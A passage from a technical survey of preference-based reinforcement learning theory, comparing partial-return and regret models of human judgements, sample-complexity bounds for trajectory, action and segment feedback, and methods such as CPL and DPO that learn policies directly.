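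The lemma bounds the error in the weights, not the loss of a policy. Zhu and colleagues remark that if the comparisons cover all directions well, a policy that acts greedily on the estimated Q* will perform well. The following bound on its loss is not in the paper. By the performance difference lemma, the loss is the sum over H steps of the average gap in Q* between the best action and the chosen one. For the greedy policy, the gap at each step is at most 2L times the error in the weights. If μ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, on the order of κ²H²L²d/(με²) comparisons therefore suffice for an ε-optimal policy. Since μ can't exceed 4L²/d, this bound is at best on the order of κ²H²d²/ε².

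Some directions don't need coverage. A feature that depends only on the state has the same value for both actions, so its weight can't be learned from the comparisons, but the weight also doesn't affect which action is best.

Gaps in the other directions can be serious. Zhu and colleagues construct a one-step task with four actions in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. In a one-step task Q* equals the reward, so this failure applies to regret as well. A pessimistic learner's loss in the same task shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues consider pessimism hard in longer tasks because it requires a lower bound on Q^π for every policy π, and the comparisons only give information about Q*.

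If the transitions are known, the learner can avoid this problem by using the performance difference lemma, though this derivation is also not in the paper. A policy's loss is the expected sum of max Q*(s,·) − Q*(s,a) over the states and actions it visits, which does not involve Q^π. For each policy, the learner can compute the largest loss under any plausible θ, then choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest. This policy is good if the data include comparisons of the best action with every alternative in the states that the best policy visits. The data need not cover other states, but finding the policy may take a lot of computation.

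### Choosing which actions to compare

Zhan and colleagues let the learner choose which actions people compare. Their algorithm REGIME-action treats each step h separately. It looks for two policies whose actions at step h differ most, on average over the states the first policy reaches, in directions that earlier choices have not covered. After N such choices, the learner runs the first policy of each pair up to step h and draws one action from each policy in the state it has reached. As in REGIME, people then compare all the action pairs in one batch. The learner fits one weight vector per step and acts greedily on the result. Zhan and colleagues assume known transitions to keep the analysis short, and note that reward-free exploration can supply them otherwise.

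Write B_adv for the largest amount that any single action can cost, κ_adv for the value of κ at that range, and R and B for the bounds on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The returned policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ once N is of order

λ·κ_adv²·B²·R²·H²·d²·log(1/δ) / ε², with λ ≥ 4R²

N is the number of comparisons for one step, so the total is HN. With the smallest permitted λ, this total grows like H³, whereas the bound for REGIME with full trajectories grows like H⁵.

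The change in κ can matter far more. Suppose an episode has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and no single decision lowers the expected return by more than 1. Comparisons of full trajectories then have κ ≈ 22,000 under either preference model, while κ_adv is about 5.1. Together with the two powers of H, this makes the bound for action comparisons about 1.9 billion times smaller if B and R stay the same. If one decision can lower the expected return by 10, κ_adv equals κ and only the factor of 100 from H² remains.

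The theorem assumes that A* is linear in known features, which is a strong assumption because of the maximum in V*. However, the proof only uses differences between actions in the same state, so it also works if Q* is linear. The learner then has to limit the estimated difference between any two actions to B_adv. It needs this limit even if A* is linear, because the printed algorithm only caps the estimated advantages from above, which allows larger differences than κ_adv covers.

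In Zhu and colleagues' bound, comparing actions doesn't have the same advantage over comparing full trajectories. The exponent grows in proportion to H for trajectories and doesn't contain H for actions, but B then bounds the weights of Q*, which can grow with H. The gain is certain only if the analysis limits the differences in Q* directly, as Zhan and colleagues intend.

Both results assume that people can judge an action by its long-term consequences. In REGIME-action, the labeller doesn't see how the episode continues or what the second action would have led to. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less true where they have less expertise. Their delivery study used mostly three-step clips, so we can't infer from it how well people compare single actions.

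### When "good" means "optimal"

Kong and Yang's algorithm learns from good/bad labels on single actions and treats them as rewards of 1 and 0. But in their introduction they describe a person who can specify good actions in any state, and such a person may well call an action "good" because it is the best one available. The algorithm can still be useful if the labels have this meaning. The analysis below is a derivation, not a published result.

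Let the label reward be 1 for an optimal action and 0 for any other. Every state has at least one optimal action, so an optimal policy collects a label reward of H. A policy that is ε-optimal for the label reward therefore takes at most ε non-optimal actions per episode on average. If G is the largest advantage gap, the most that a single action can cost, then

true loss ≤ ε · G

With ε = 0.01 and G = 10, the policy loses at most 0.1.

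The number of labels in Kong and Yang's theorem doesn't depend on the tolerance ε, so reducing ε increases only the number of episodes. For the task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the tabular bound from 96 million episodes to about 8.2 billion.

This reading also allows rewards that aren't binary. If one route is worth 2 and another is worth 10, the labeller marks the turn into the poorer route "bad" because its reward is 8 lower. The labeller has to do the planning that the algorithm would otherwise do.

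The function class now has to describe which actions are optimal, and this can be hard even if Q* is very simple. Suppose that two actions in one state have Q* values of 1 and 2, and two actions in another state have values of 3 and 4. The actions with values 2 and 4 are optimal, but the one with value 3 is not. No cutoff on Q* separates the optimal actions from the others, so a logistic model with Q* as its only feature can't represent which actions are optimal. A lookup table always can, and Kong and Yang already learn a separate reward function for each step, so the optimality reading requires no extra parameters in the tabular case.

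Near-ties cause more trouble, because the number of labels grows like 1/Δ² as the margin Δ around one half shrinks. If people's answers depend smoothly on how much an action costs, two actions of almost equal value get almost equal probabilities. One simple model is

P("good") = σ( A*(s,a) + c )

where c is the cost at which the person is undecided. If the second-best action costs g, the best placement for c is halfway, at g/2. The margin is then σ(g/2) − ½, or about g/8 for small g.

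| Cost of the second-best action | Δ | 1/Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.00125 | 640,000 |

Confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm, so a project could ask people to approve of any action whose regret is below a small amount c. Under the model above, optimal actions and actions with regret above 2c then have a margin of at least σ(c) − ½, or about c/4. The learner may misjudge actions in between, but each has regret of at most 2c, so the total loss is at most 2cH + εG. Limiting 2cH to half of a target loss t requires c = t/(4H), which makes 1/Δ² about 256H²/t², or about 2.6 million for ten steps and t = 0.1.

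The number of labels thus depends on the desired accuracy again. Multiplying it by Kong and Yang's H·dim(F)² gives a number of order H³·dim(F)²/t², which scales with the horizon, the dimension and the accuracy as the total for REGIME-action does. Good/bad labels keep their advantage only if the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best.

### Clips that start and stop in different places

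Short segments usually begin in different states and end before the episode does. In a deterministic task, a segment's scores under the two models then differ by the change in V* from its start to its end, as in the delivery study. Two three-step drives show how much this can matter. Each step gives a reward of −1 on smooth road and −2 on rough road.

| | Drive 1: rough road, towards the goal | Drive 2: smooth road, away from the goal |
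|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −6 | −3 |
| V* at the start | −12 | −5 |
| V* at the end | −6 | −8 |
| Change in V* | +6 | −3 |
| Segment regret | 0 | 6 |

The partial-return model predicts that people prefer drive 2 with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95. The regret model predicts that they prefer drive 1 with probability σ(6) ≈ 0.998. The score difference moves from −3 to +6, a shift of 9 that equals the difference between the two changes in V*.

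A learner can represent these preferences by adding one unknown weight for the value of each state in which a segment starts or ends. The feature for that weight is +1 if the segment ends in the state and −1 if it starts there. In a task with 20 states and 10 steps, this adds up to about 200 weights. Complete episodes that share a starting state would need none of these weights.

Several guarantees that survive the change from partial return to regret for complete episodes fail for clips:

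- *Exploratory Preference Optimization* and SE-POPO compare complete answers to the same prompt, where the two models agree. For two unfinished answers they can disagree, because a person who judges by regret takes into account how well each answer could still end.
- Zhu and colleagues' theorem for trajectories assumes a common initial state and full episodes.
- In LPbRL and REGIME, the proof relates the feature differences that people judge to the average differences between full episodes of two policies. Clips cut from somewhere in the episodes break this link.
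- MCP measures coverage for comparisons of full trajectories, so its coefficient C_R says nothing about clips.

The preference-to-reward interface combined with UCBVI-BF covers one-step clips from different states, since it compares single state-action pairs with a fixed reference. When A* replaces the reward, the interface returns optimal advantages up to a constant, and the performance difference lemma turns its guarantee into one about true reward. However, the lookup table needs an entry for every step. With ten steps, this multiplies the bound on judgements by 100, not counting the effect of A*'s wider range.

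LPbRL can also be adapted if people compare two episodes piece by piece, for example steps 1 to 5 of each, then steps 6 to 10. The feature differences of the m pieces add up to the difference between the full episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the pieces contain at least 1/m as much information in every direction, as measured by the data matrix. The number of rounds therefore grows by at most a factor of m, apart from the effect of κ. If no decision has regret above 1 in a ten-step task, cutting each episode in half lowers κ from 22,000 to 150, and κ² by a factor of about 21,000. This result and the interface result are both unpublished derivations.

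### Theory for segment feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments, and a person gives each one a thumbs up or down. The probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward, so the labels follow partial return and involve no comparison. Rewards lie between −r_max and r_max. When the transitions are known, their algorithm SegBiTS fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, adds random noise and plans with the result, which takes little computation.

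Earlier proofs for whole trajectories don't apply directly, because segments of the same episode depend on each other. Du and colleagues prove new bounds on the learner's regret that contain a factor of exp(H·r_max/2m). They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of almost this size. Like a large κ, this factor comes from labels that are nearly certain.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the theory to linear MDPs. For thumbs-up labels and known transitions, their lower bound on the learner's regret over K episodes is of order

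exp( H·r_max/(2m) ) · d · √(Km)

Reaching an average loss of ε then takes on the order of d²·m·exp(H·r_max/m)/ε² episodes, with m labels in each. The table shows the effect of m, calculated from this formula for ten steps and r_max = 1, leaving out the factors d² and 1/ε².

| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | Episodes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 300 | 590 |
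| 5 | 2 | 37 | 180 |
| 10 | 1 | 27 | 270 |

Increasing the number of segments m always reduces the number of episodes needed, but the number of labels needed is lowest at m = H·r_max/2, when the total reward of a segment ranges from −2 to 2. The upper bounds contain other factors that depend on m, so the best number of segments for an actual algorithm may differ.

If people instead report a segment's total reward as a noisy number, how finely each episode is divided hardly matters. Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order d√(HK) for every m, up to logarithms. They also let the learner choose where to cut each episode. Equal segments give the best bound, and cutting according to the features of the visited states changes only logarithmic factors.

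Upper bounds for labels based on regret can be derived from the existing ones by substituting A* for the reward and G for r_max. Both papers assume that the reward function is the same at every step, so the state has to include the step number, which makes a lookup table H times larger. In a linear MDP, A* is generally not linear in the original features, so Liu and colleagues' bounds apply only with richer features. The labels also need a constant offset, because without one even an optimal segment, whose score is zero, would get a thumbs up only half the time. The lower bounds don't carry over automatically, because their proofs use hard tasks with labels based on total reward.

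### Which start states the clips must cover

In the theory of segment feedback, people label every segment of every episode, so the labelled segments start wherever the learner's policies go. A dataset of selected segments may not cover all of those places. For example, every segment might come from the first half of an episode and end at a junction. People who judge by regret would then reveal how valuable it is to reach the junction, because they take that value into account, but not which way to turn there.

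The identifiability theorem of Knox and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that every pair of segments appears infinitely often. A finite dataset needs a weaker condition. One can be derived by dividing each episode into H/k pieces of k steps, where k is the length of the clips. Let η be the average error in the estimated regret of a piece, taken over the start states in the data and for any way of acting from them. Let C be the largest factor by which a state is more common at the start of a piece, under either the best policy or the learned one, than among the clips. A learner that plans with its estimates then returns a policy with

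true loss ≤ 2 · C · (H/k) · η

In the task with 20 states and 10 steps, five-step clips give H/k = 2. If the clips for each half of the episode start equally often in all 20 states, C is at most 20, and a loss of 0.1 requires η = 0.00125. If their start states occur in the same proportions as under both policies, C is 1 and η can be 0.025. If the data lack a start state that either policy reaches, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

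Comparisons between segments with the same start state can be enough under the regret model. They leave one unknown constant per start state, but the best segment from any state has an expected regret of zero, so the constants are fixed if the data include an optimal segment from each relevant start state. Partial return has no such reference point, so a learner that assumes partial return also needs comparisons that link different start states. A project that can still collect segments could start them in states that its current best policy visits, and add segments from other states when the policy begins to reach them.

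## Turning the learned function into a policy

Fitting a preference model gives the learner a function g that assigns a number to every action in every state. To get a policy from g, the learner can plan, by choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of g over the episode, or act greedily, by taking the action with the largest g in each state. Planning is the natural use of a reward and acting greedily is the natural use of an optimal advantage A*, but the comparisons don't show which of the two g is. Most algorithms assume partial return and plan. If people judge by segment regret, these algorithms plan with an estimate of A*. Knox and colleagues study the consequences in their paper on mistaking the optimal advantage for reward.

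### Planning with the exact optimal advantage

If g is exactly A*, the mistake does no harm. As shown earlier, the optimal value is zero in every state when A* is the reward, so the best achievable sum after taking action a in state s is g(s,a). A planner then picks the action with the largest g, as a greedy learner does. Knox and colleagues prove this for any reward function whose largest value in every state is zero. A* is such a function, so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The discount factor makes no difference because it only multiplies future values, which are zero.

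A* can even be easier to learn from than the true reward, because its value for an action already reflects all later consequences. Knox and colleagues trained Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, on 100 random grids. It learned faster with an estimate of A* from 100,000 error-free preferences than with the true reward, and faster still with the exact A*. But a learner that knows g is an advantage can skip this training and choose the action with the highest g in each state.

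### How much estimation errors can cost

In practice, g contains errors. Suppose every episode has H steps and g(s,a) differs from A*(s,a) by at most ε for every state and action. The following derivation, which is not a published theorem, shows that planning with g and acting greedily on g each lose at most 2Hε of true reward.

A greedy learner takes an action â with g(s,â) ≥ g(s,a*), where a* is an optimal action. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so

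A*(s,â) ≥ g(s,â) − ε ≥ g(s,a*) − ε ≥ A*(s,a*) − 2ε = −2ε

Each step therefore costs at most 2ε, and by the performance difference lemma the whole episode costs at most 2Hε.

With a planner, the errors in g change any policy's expected sum by at most Hε. The planned policy's expected sum of g is at least as large as the optimal policy's, so its expected sum of A* is at most 2Hε lower. By the same lemma, this difference equals the reward it loses. With ten steps, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires ε = 0.005 in both cases.

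Both uses have the same bound, but they are vulnerable to different errors. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that the first of ten actions takes the agent to region A or region B, where it stays for the other nine steps. Going to B loses 1.7 units of reward. The estimates for the first step are exact, but g is 0.1 too low for every action in A and 0.1 too high for every action in B. A planner calculates −0.9 for A and −1.7 + 0.9 = −0.8 for B, so it goes to B and loses 1.7. A greedy learner compares 0 with −1.7 and goes to A. A planner adds up errors that are the same for all actions in a state, but such errors never affect a greedy choice.

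### Constant shifts and loops

The simplest error of this kind is a constant c added to g everywhere, which can't be detected from comparisons between equally long segments. As with rewards, the shift is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but it can lead to a very bad plan if they don't.

In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, a step away from the goal has an optimal advantage of −2, and the step back has 0. Shifting every advantage by c makes this detour add 2c − 2 to the sum. If c is above 1, the planner gains by stepping back and forth forever. A negative shift can make the planner end the episode too early. Suppose the goal is ten steps away and the agent could instead end the episode at once, with an optimal advantage of −5. With c = −1, the route to the goal has a sum of −10 and the early exit has −6, so the planner exits, and its return is 5 below optimal.

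Knox and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of loops, segments that start and end in the same state. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, a planner never ends the episode if any loop has a positive sum of g, and always ends it if every loop has a negative sum. With the exact A*, no loop has a positive sum, but estimation errors can create one.

The researchers therefore predicted that planning would do worse than acting greedily when the loops push it the wrong way, and at least as well when they push it the right way. They tested this on 90 tiny grids. In a third of them, the best policy never ends the episode. They used 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences between segments of one or two steps, with and without noise, for 1,080 runs in total. Planning and acting greedily performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those differences matched the prediction. In the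 other two runs, both policies were nearly optimal. The prediction came from an analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so these results support it less strongly than a test on new tasks would.

### Repairing the shift

Knox and colleagues' remedy for partial return, which adds segments that end early and counts zero for their remaining steps, also helps here. To see why, suppose one optimal three-step segment reaches the goal after one step and another has not reached it after three. Both have zero segment regret, so people should prefer each equally often. The shifted function assigns c to the segment that ends early and 3c to the other, and these are equal only if c = 0.

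Knox and colleagues tested the remedy on 30 random grids with three-step segments. It moved the largest g in each state closer to zero at every dataset size (p < 10⁻⁷), though not all the way. Planning improved significantly at every size except the smallest, 300 preferences (p < 0.0007 for error-free labels), while acting greedily hardly changed. The caption that gives these p-values swaps the names of the two methods, but the main text and appendix support this reading, as does the theory, since a constant can't change a greedy choice. In the AAAI version, Knox and colleagues conclude that planning with the learned function works in tasks of variable length only with this uncommon change to data collection. Even then, it does somewhat worse than acting greedily.

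In the published guarantees, the state includes the step number, so an agent never returns to the same state within an episode and loops cannot occur.

A more direct repair subtracts the largest value in each state:

g′(s,a) = g(s,a) − the largest g(s,a′) among the actions a′

The largest g′ in every state is then zero, so planning with g′ gives the greedy policy for g, whatever the episode length. The subtraction removes constant shifts and errors like those in regions A and B. In 90 small grids, Knox and colleagues found no difference between planning with g′ and acting greedily. They still advise against the subtraction in practice, because it can change the best policy if people judge by partial return.

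### When the learned function is a reward

Suppose an episode has two steps. A quick action gives a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while a patient action gives nothing at the first and 5 at the second. The table shows the reward a learner collects if it has estimated g perfectly.

| People judge by | g for the quick action | g for the patient action and the next step | Planning collects | Acting greedily collects |
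|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 0, then 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Segment regret | −4 | 0, then 0 | 5 | 5 |

Planning with g is correct under either preference model, but acting greedily on g is short-sighted if g is the true reward. Subtracting each state's maximum from g makes planning short-sighted in that case too. In the first row, the subtraction changes the values at the start to 0 and −1 and the later 5 to 0, so the planner takes the quick action.

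A team that doesn't know which model people follow should therefore plan, provided that the horizon is fixed and the function class contains both r and A*. Representing A* can take many more weights, as the analysis of full episodes showed. In practice, planning also needs either a model of the transitions or more experience in the environment.

Companies that fine-tune language models often act greedily without saying so. Knox and colleagues point out that the training of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other chat models treated each reply as if nothing followed it, which amounts to a discount factor of zero, although people use these models in multi-turn conversations. If raters judge a reply only by its immediate merit, such training undervalues a clarifying question that leads to a better answer in the next turn. If they judge by segment regret, their judgments already reflect later turns, and the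 same training favors the right reply. Knox and colleagues prefer this interpretation because it removes an assumption that the developers didn't justify. Whether raters take later turns into account is an empirical question.

### When comparisons determine only sums

Acting greedily can fail even if people judge by segment regret and the learner has unlimited data. If people compare only complete trajectories, their answers may determine the differences between the trajectories' sums of g but not how each sum divides among the steps. In the two-step task, the quick trajectory has a sum of −4 and the patient one 0. A learner could equally fit the values in the first row of the table, whose sums, 1 and 5, also differ by 4. Planning with those values still collects 5, while acting greedily on them collects 1.

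The proof in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* shows why planning tolerates this ambiguity. For each trajectory, it adds up the errors of the learned reward over the steps. The effect of these errors on the guarantee is at most

√( H · C · variance of the summed error over the dataset )

where C measures how well the data cover the policy to be matched. In the two-step task, the summed error is 5 for both trajectories, so its variance is zero and it costs nothing.

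This ambiguity does not affect the guarantees for trajectory comparisons in earlier sections, because algorithms such as LPbRL, REGIME and PR-LSVI choose policies by their summed scores. REGIME-action acts greedily, but it learns from people's comparisons of two actions in the same state, which determine exactly the differences it needs.

Restricting g to functions whose largest value in every state is zero lets a learner act greedily after trajectory comparisons. The argument is by backward induction and is not a published result. Comparing two trajectories that differ only in their last action gives the difference between those actions' values, and the restriction then determines the values themselves. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step in turn. In the two-step task, only the second row of the table satisfies the restriction.

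### Learning the policy directly

CPL, the method in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, builds a similar restriction into the policy. With a weight α on the maximum-entropy bonus for varied choices, the optimal advantage is

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

A segment's score is then α times the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. The learner adjusts the policy π to minimise

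−log σ( α Σ log π(action | state) over the preferred segment − α Σ log π(action | state) over the other )

This is the usual maximum-likelihood loss with log-probabilities in place of rewards. The published version also discounts later steps. For example, let α = 1 and suppose a policy gives both actions in one segment a probability of 0.9, and the two actions in another segment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The segments' scores differ by log 9, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first segment is 0.9.

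CPL therefore needs no reward function, transition model or planning. Because probabilities add up to 1, the learner can't add a constant to all the scores, and every policy it could learn is optimal for some reward function. DPO is the special case of CPL in which the segments are one step long and start in the same state.

CPL's theorem assumes unlimited preferences. Its printed proof sums e^(A/α) over the possible last actions of a segment and uses the fact that the sum is 1, but this step fails with discounting. Comparing segments that differ only in their last action, as in the argument above, repairs the proof. The policy CPL recovers is optimal for reward plus bonus, not for reward alone. Since the bonus is at most α log|𝒜| per step for |𝒜| actions, the policy's reward over H steps falls short of the optimum by at most αH log|𝒜|, by a short derivation that isn't in the paper. With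 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.1, this bound is about 1.4.

With finite data, many policies can fit the answers equally well. In a task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a policy has 600 free probabilities, so 300 comparisons leave at least 300 directions in which it can change without affecting the loss. Some of the best-fitting policies may strongly favour actions that never appear in the data. CPL therefore multiplies the score of the rejected segment by a factor λ below 1, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions. A proposition shows that this breaks ties as intended, but it doesn't bound how much reward the policy may lose. The paper also calls the training loss convex, which normally means that an optimiser can find the minimum. The loss is convex if the log-probabilities can vary freely, but they are constrained because the probabilities must add up to 1.

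### How CPL compares with planning

*Contrastive Preference Learning* compares CPL with P-IQL, which fits a reward under the partial-return model and then finds a policy with a standard offline algorithm. A program labeled the comparisons by estimating each segment's regret, so the reward P-IQL fitted was in effect an estimate of A*. Both methods learned six simulated robot-arm tasks from 64-step segments, recorded from policies that succeeded about half the time. CPL did better in five of the six tasks when each segment appeared in only one comparison. When the input was camera images instead of exact positions, CPL did better in four tasks and tied in one if each segment appeared in many comparisons, but the methods performed about equally if each appeared in few. In the image experiments, CPL took 10.2 hours to train and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million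 parameters for P-IQL.

The paper also tested CPL on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human preferences each. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three, but on the fourth it scored 48 to P-IQL's 72. One person had apparently labelled that dataset by fixed rules, which may explain why the regret model didn't suit it.

Cho and colleagues repeated the robot-arm comparison to test their own method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL). The table shows the success rates they reported, in percent, averaged over the six tasks. The mixed data combine recordings from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time.

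| Data | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, all pairs compared | 51 | 63 | 68 |
| One source, one comparison per segment | 51 | 69 | 72 |
| Mixed, all pairs compared | 34 | 52 | 57 |
| Mixed, one comparison per segment | 40 | 58 | 66 |

Here P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of 24 combinations of task and dataset, the reverse of the original finding. Cho and colleagues used untruncated recordings and a simpler labelling procedure, and they note that their labels may be noisier. The two sets of experiments therefore don't settle whether learning the policy directly works better than planning.

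PPL did better than CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations, but better than P-IQL in only 14. It has about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

### Methods that build on CPL

PPL uses the score Q^π(s,a) − V*(s) discussed earlier, where π is the policy that produced the segment. To compute it without a reward, Cho and colleagues prove that

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α · D(s,a)

where both Q functions include the entropy bonus. D(s,a) adds up how much π differs from the optimal policy in the states it visits after taking a, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is therefore CPL's α log π*(a|s) minus α·D(s,a). In practice the learner estimates D from the next few steps of the recorded segment, and with no such steps PPL becomes CPL. If nobody knows which policy produced a segment, the learner can assume one that always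 takes the recorded actions. This lowered performance only slightly with data from one source, but substantially with mixed data.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of score to partial chains of reasoning. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge an unfinished argument by where it is likely to lead. Their analysis also shows why a policy doesn't determine the reward of each step. Adding any function of the current state to the reward, and subtracting its discounted expected value at the next state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a one-step task the extra term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, but not between single steps of a longer chain. They report gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference benchmarks.

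Other papers use CPL as a component. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) applies it to labels from a vision-language model, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. *SP3O* (2026) instead improves the policy with gradient steps computed from segment preferences. It handles random transitions and segments that start in different states, and needs no reward model or state-value estimates.

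None of the theorems described here for these methods establishes how many judgements are enough. The theorems of Cho and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues give the training formulas, and the theorem for *SP3O* shows that the method's gradient points in the right direction. In its review of offline methods, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes only methods that learn a reward model as provably efficient. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* and SE-POPO learn a policy directly and have finite-sample guarantees, but these guarantees cover only deterministic or one-step tasks.

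A team that knows the transitions can still combine CPL with a guarantee. It could train CPL with several values of α and λ, then use LPbRL to choose among the resulting policies, since LPbRL works with any fixed list of policies. The guarantee would cover this choice if people judge by segment regret and the features can represent it.

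## Preferences that follow neither model

In the delivery study, neither model predicted people's answers much better than a coin flip. When this happens, the pattern of errors suggests what to try next. If the answers depend on what people expect to happen after a clip ends, a different score may fit. If the same clip gets different answers depending on what came before it, the score has to include something about the person's state of mind. And if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no score fits, so the learner needs a guarantee that doesn't assume a score.

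### Adding what the person expects next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the person's own forecast to the partial return. They call the result the bootstrapped return:

B(ξ) = R(ξ) + V(last state)

V(s) is the person's estimate, possibly wrong, of the reward that will follow state s. The preference probability is again a logistic function of the difference in scores. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model with V set to the true V*.

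If the forecast is V*, the identity that splits return into skill and luck gives, for a segment,

B(ξ) = V*(first state) − D(ξ) + luck term

Unlike segment regret, bootstrapped return therefore increases with a good start and with good luck. In the comparison of short clips, drive 1, on rough road towards the goal, has a bootstrapped return of −6 − 6 = −12, and drive 2, on smooth road away from it, has −3 − 8 = −11. Under bootstrapped return, people would prefer drive 2 with probability 0.73, compared with 0.95 under partial return and 0.002 under regret.

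After a complete episode, V is zero, so the bootstrapped return equals the return. The guarantees for complete episodes judged by partial return therefore apply unchanged, with the same difficulties with the lottery.

Marklund and Van Roy's main argument concerns false beliefs. In their example, one clip shows a robot moving to the left edge of a grid and another shows it moving towards a treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the right next to the treasure, may prefer the first clip. A learner that assumes regret and uses the true grid can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to the forecast V and still estimate the reward correctly.

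Their alignment theorem makes this precise for tasks that continue forever. It assumes that some reward function describes which long-run futures the person wants, and that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined policy and transitions can be wrong, but they must lead to the same long-run state frequencies from every starting state. Under these assumptions, some pair (r, V) reproduces all preferences between segments, and in every such pair r ranks the long-run futures correctly. Like the identifiability theorem for regret, this result needs unlimited comparisons and gives no sample bound.

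The theorem does not need a particular form of noise, because long segments can take the place of noise. In the lottery, error-free answers about single gambles are the same for a prize of 9 and a prize of 11. But suppose that a segment can contain two gambles, one won and one lost. It totals −1 with the smaller prize and +1 with the larger, so comparing it with two safe choices reveals which action is better. (This example is not in the paper.)

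In a simulation, two artificial judges had the same reward, for a robot reaching one corner of a 5 by 5 grid, but one judge's forecasts assumed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the shared reward from either judge's answers. Reducing the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons of clips of length three, or 300 for each of the 50 unknown rewards and values. Larger forecasts slowed learning considerably. Comparing clips that end in the same state helped, because the forecasts then cancel.

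In the delivery data of Knox and colleagues, the fitted weight on the first state's value is about halfway between −1, the weight under regret, and 0, the weight under bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy mention that their model could include another term for the first state, which would cover both cases in deterministic tasks.

### When the judgement depends on a hidden state

A reader who has already lost patience with a text may judge its next sentence more harshly. Kausik and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2025, model this with an internal state u that the learner never observes, such as the reader's mood or confidence that the text is going somewhere. People give feedback at p chosen steps of each episode. When they compare two episodes at step h, the probability that they prefer the first is

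σ( r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h) − r_h(s′_h, u′_h, a′_h) )

where the primes mark the second episode. The value of a policy is the average sum of r_h over the p feedback steps. Under partial return and regret, a step contributes the same amount whatever came before it. Here the amount can depend on the whole history, through u.

The guarantees require u_h to be a fixed function of the history, unknown but from a known class. Each r_h is then a function of the history in some class F_h. For good/bad labels at the p steps, the algorithm POR-UCRL plans optimistically, as OMLE does. Its learner's regret is at most of order

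( p·|𝒮|·√(H|𝒜|) + Σ_h √(d_h·c_h) ) · √T

up to logarithms, where d_h is the eluder dimension of F_h and c_h the logarithm of its covering number. The printed bound doesn't show how it depends on the slope of the link function, although the assumptions limit that slope.

A standard algorithm could be run with the entire history as the state, but with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10¹⁹ histories, and the transition term would grow with that number. POR-UCRL avoids this growth because the environment still depends only on the current state. The policy, however, has to depend on the past. Kausik and colleagues prove that a method restricted to policies that depend only on the current state and step can have regret proportional to T.

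For comparisons, they consider only policies that could still be optimal and play the most uncertain pair, as LPbRL does. The function class then consists of differences between two rewards, and its eluder dimension is at most nine times that of the original class at half the tolerance. Comparing episodes instead of labelling them therefore adds only a constant factor to this part of the bound.

The eluder dimension itself can be very large. Consider a combination lock on which each digit clicks only if all digits so far are correct. With feedback only at the end, any algorithm has regret of order at least √(|𝒜|^H·T), where |𝒜|^H is 10,000 for four digits with ten options each. A person who got feedback at every digit could find the combination one digit at a time, but POR-UCRL's bound stays exponential because it treats the steps separately. Kausik and colleagues analyse another algorithm,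 GOLF, using a dimension that measures how hard a step is once the learner has mastered the earlier ones. For the lock, this dimension is 10 instead of about 10,000.

Segment regret also fits this framework, by a short derivation that is not in the paper. Suppose people compare steps 1 to 5 of two episodes, then steps 6 to 10, and judge each piece by its segment regret. Let u be the sum of optimal advantages since the last question. The framework's value of a policy is then its average negated segment regret over the whole episode, so the bound on the learner's regret is again a bound on lost reward.

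Under bootstrapped return, a learner that adds up the scores of segments can choose the worse plan. Suppose plan X collects a reward of 5 in the first half and nothing in the second, while plan Y collects nothing and then 4. A person who forecasts accurately scores the halves of X at 5 and 0, and those of Y at 4 and 4. The sum counts Y's reward twice, once as a forecast and once when it arrives, so the learner chooses Y although X collects more.

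### Preference functions without a score

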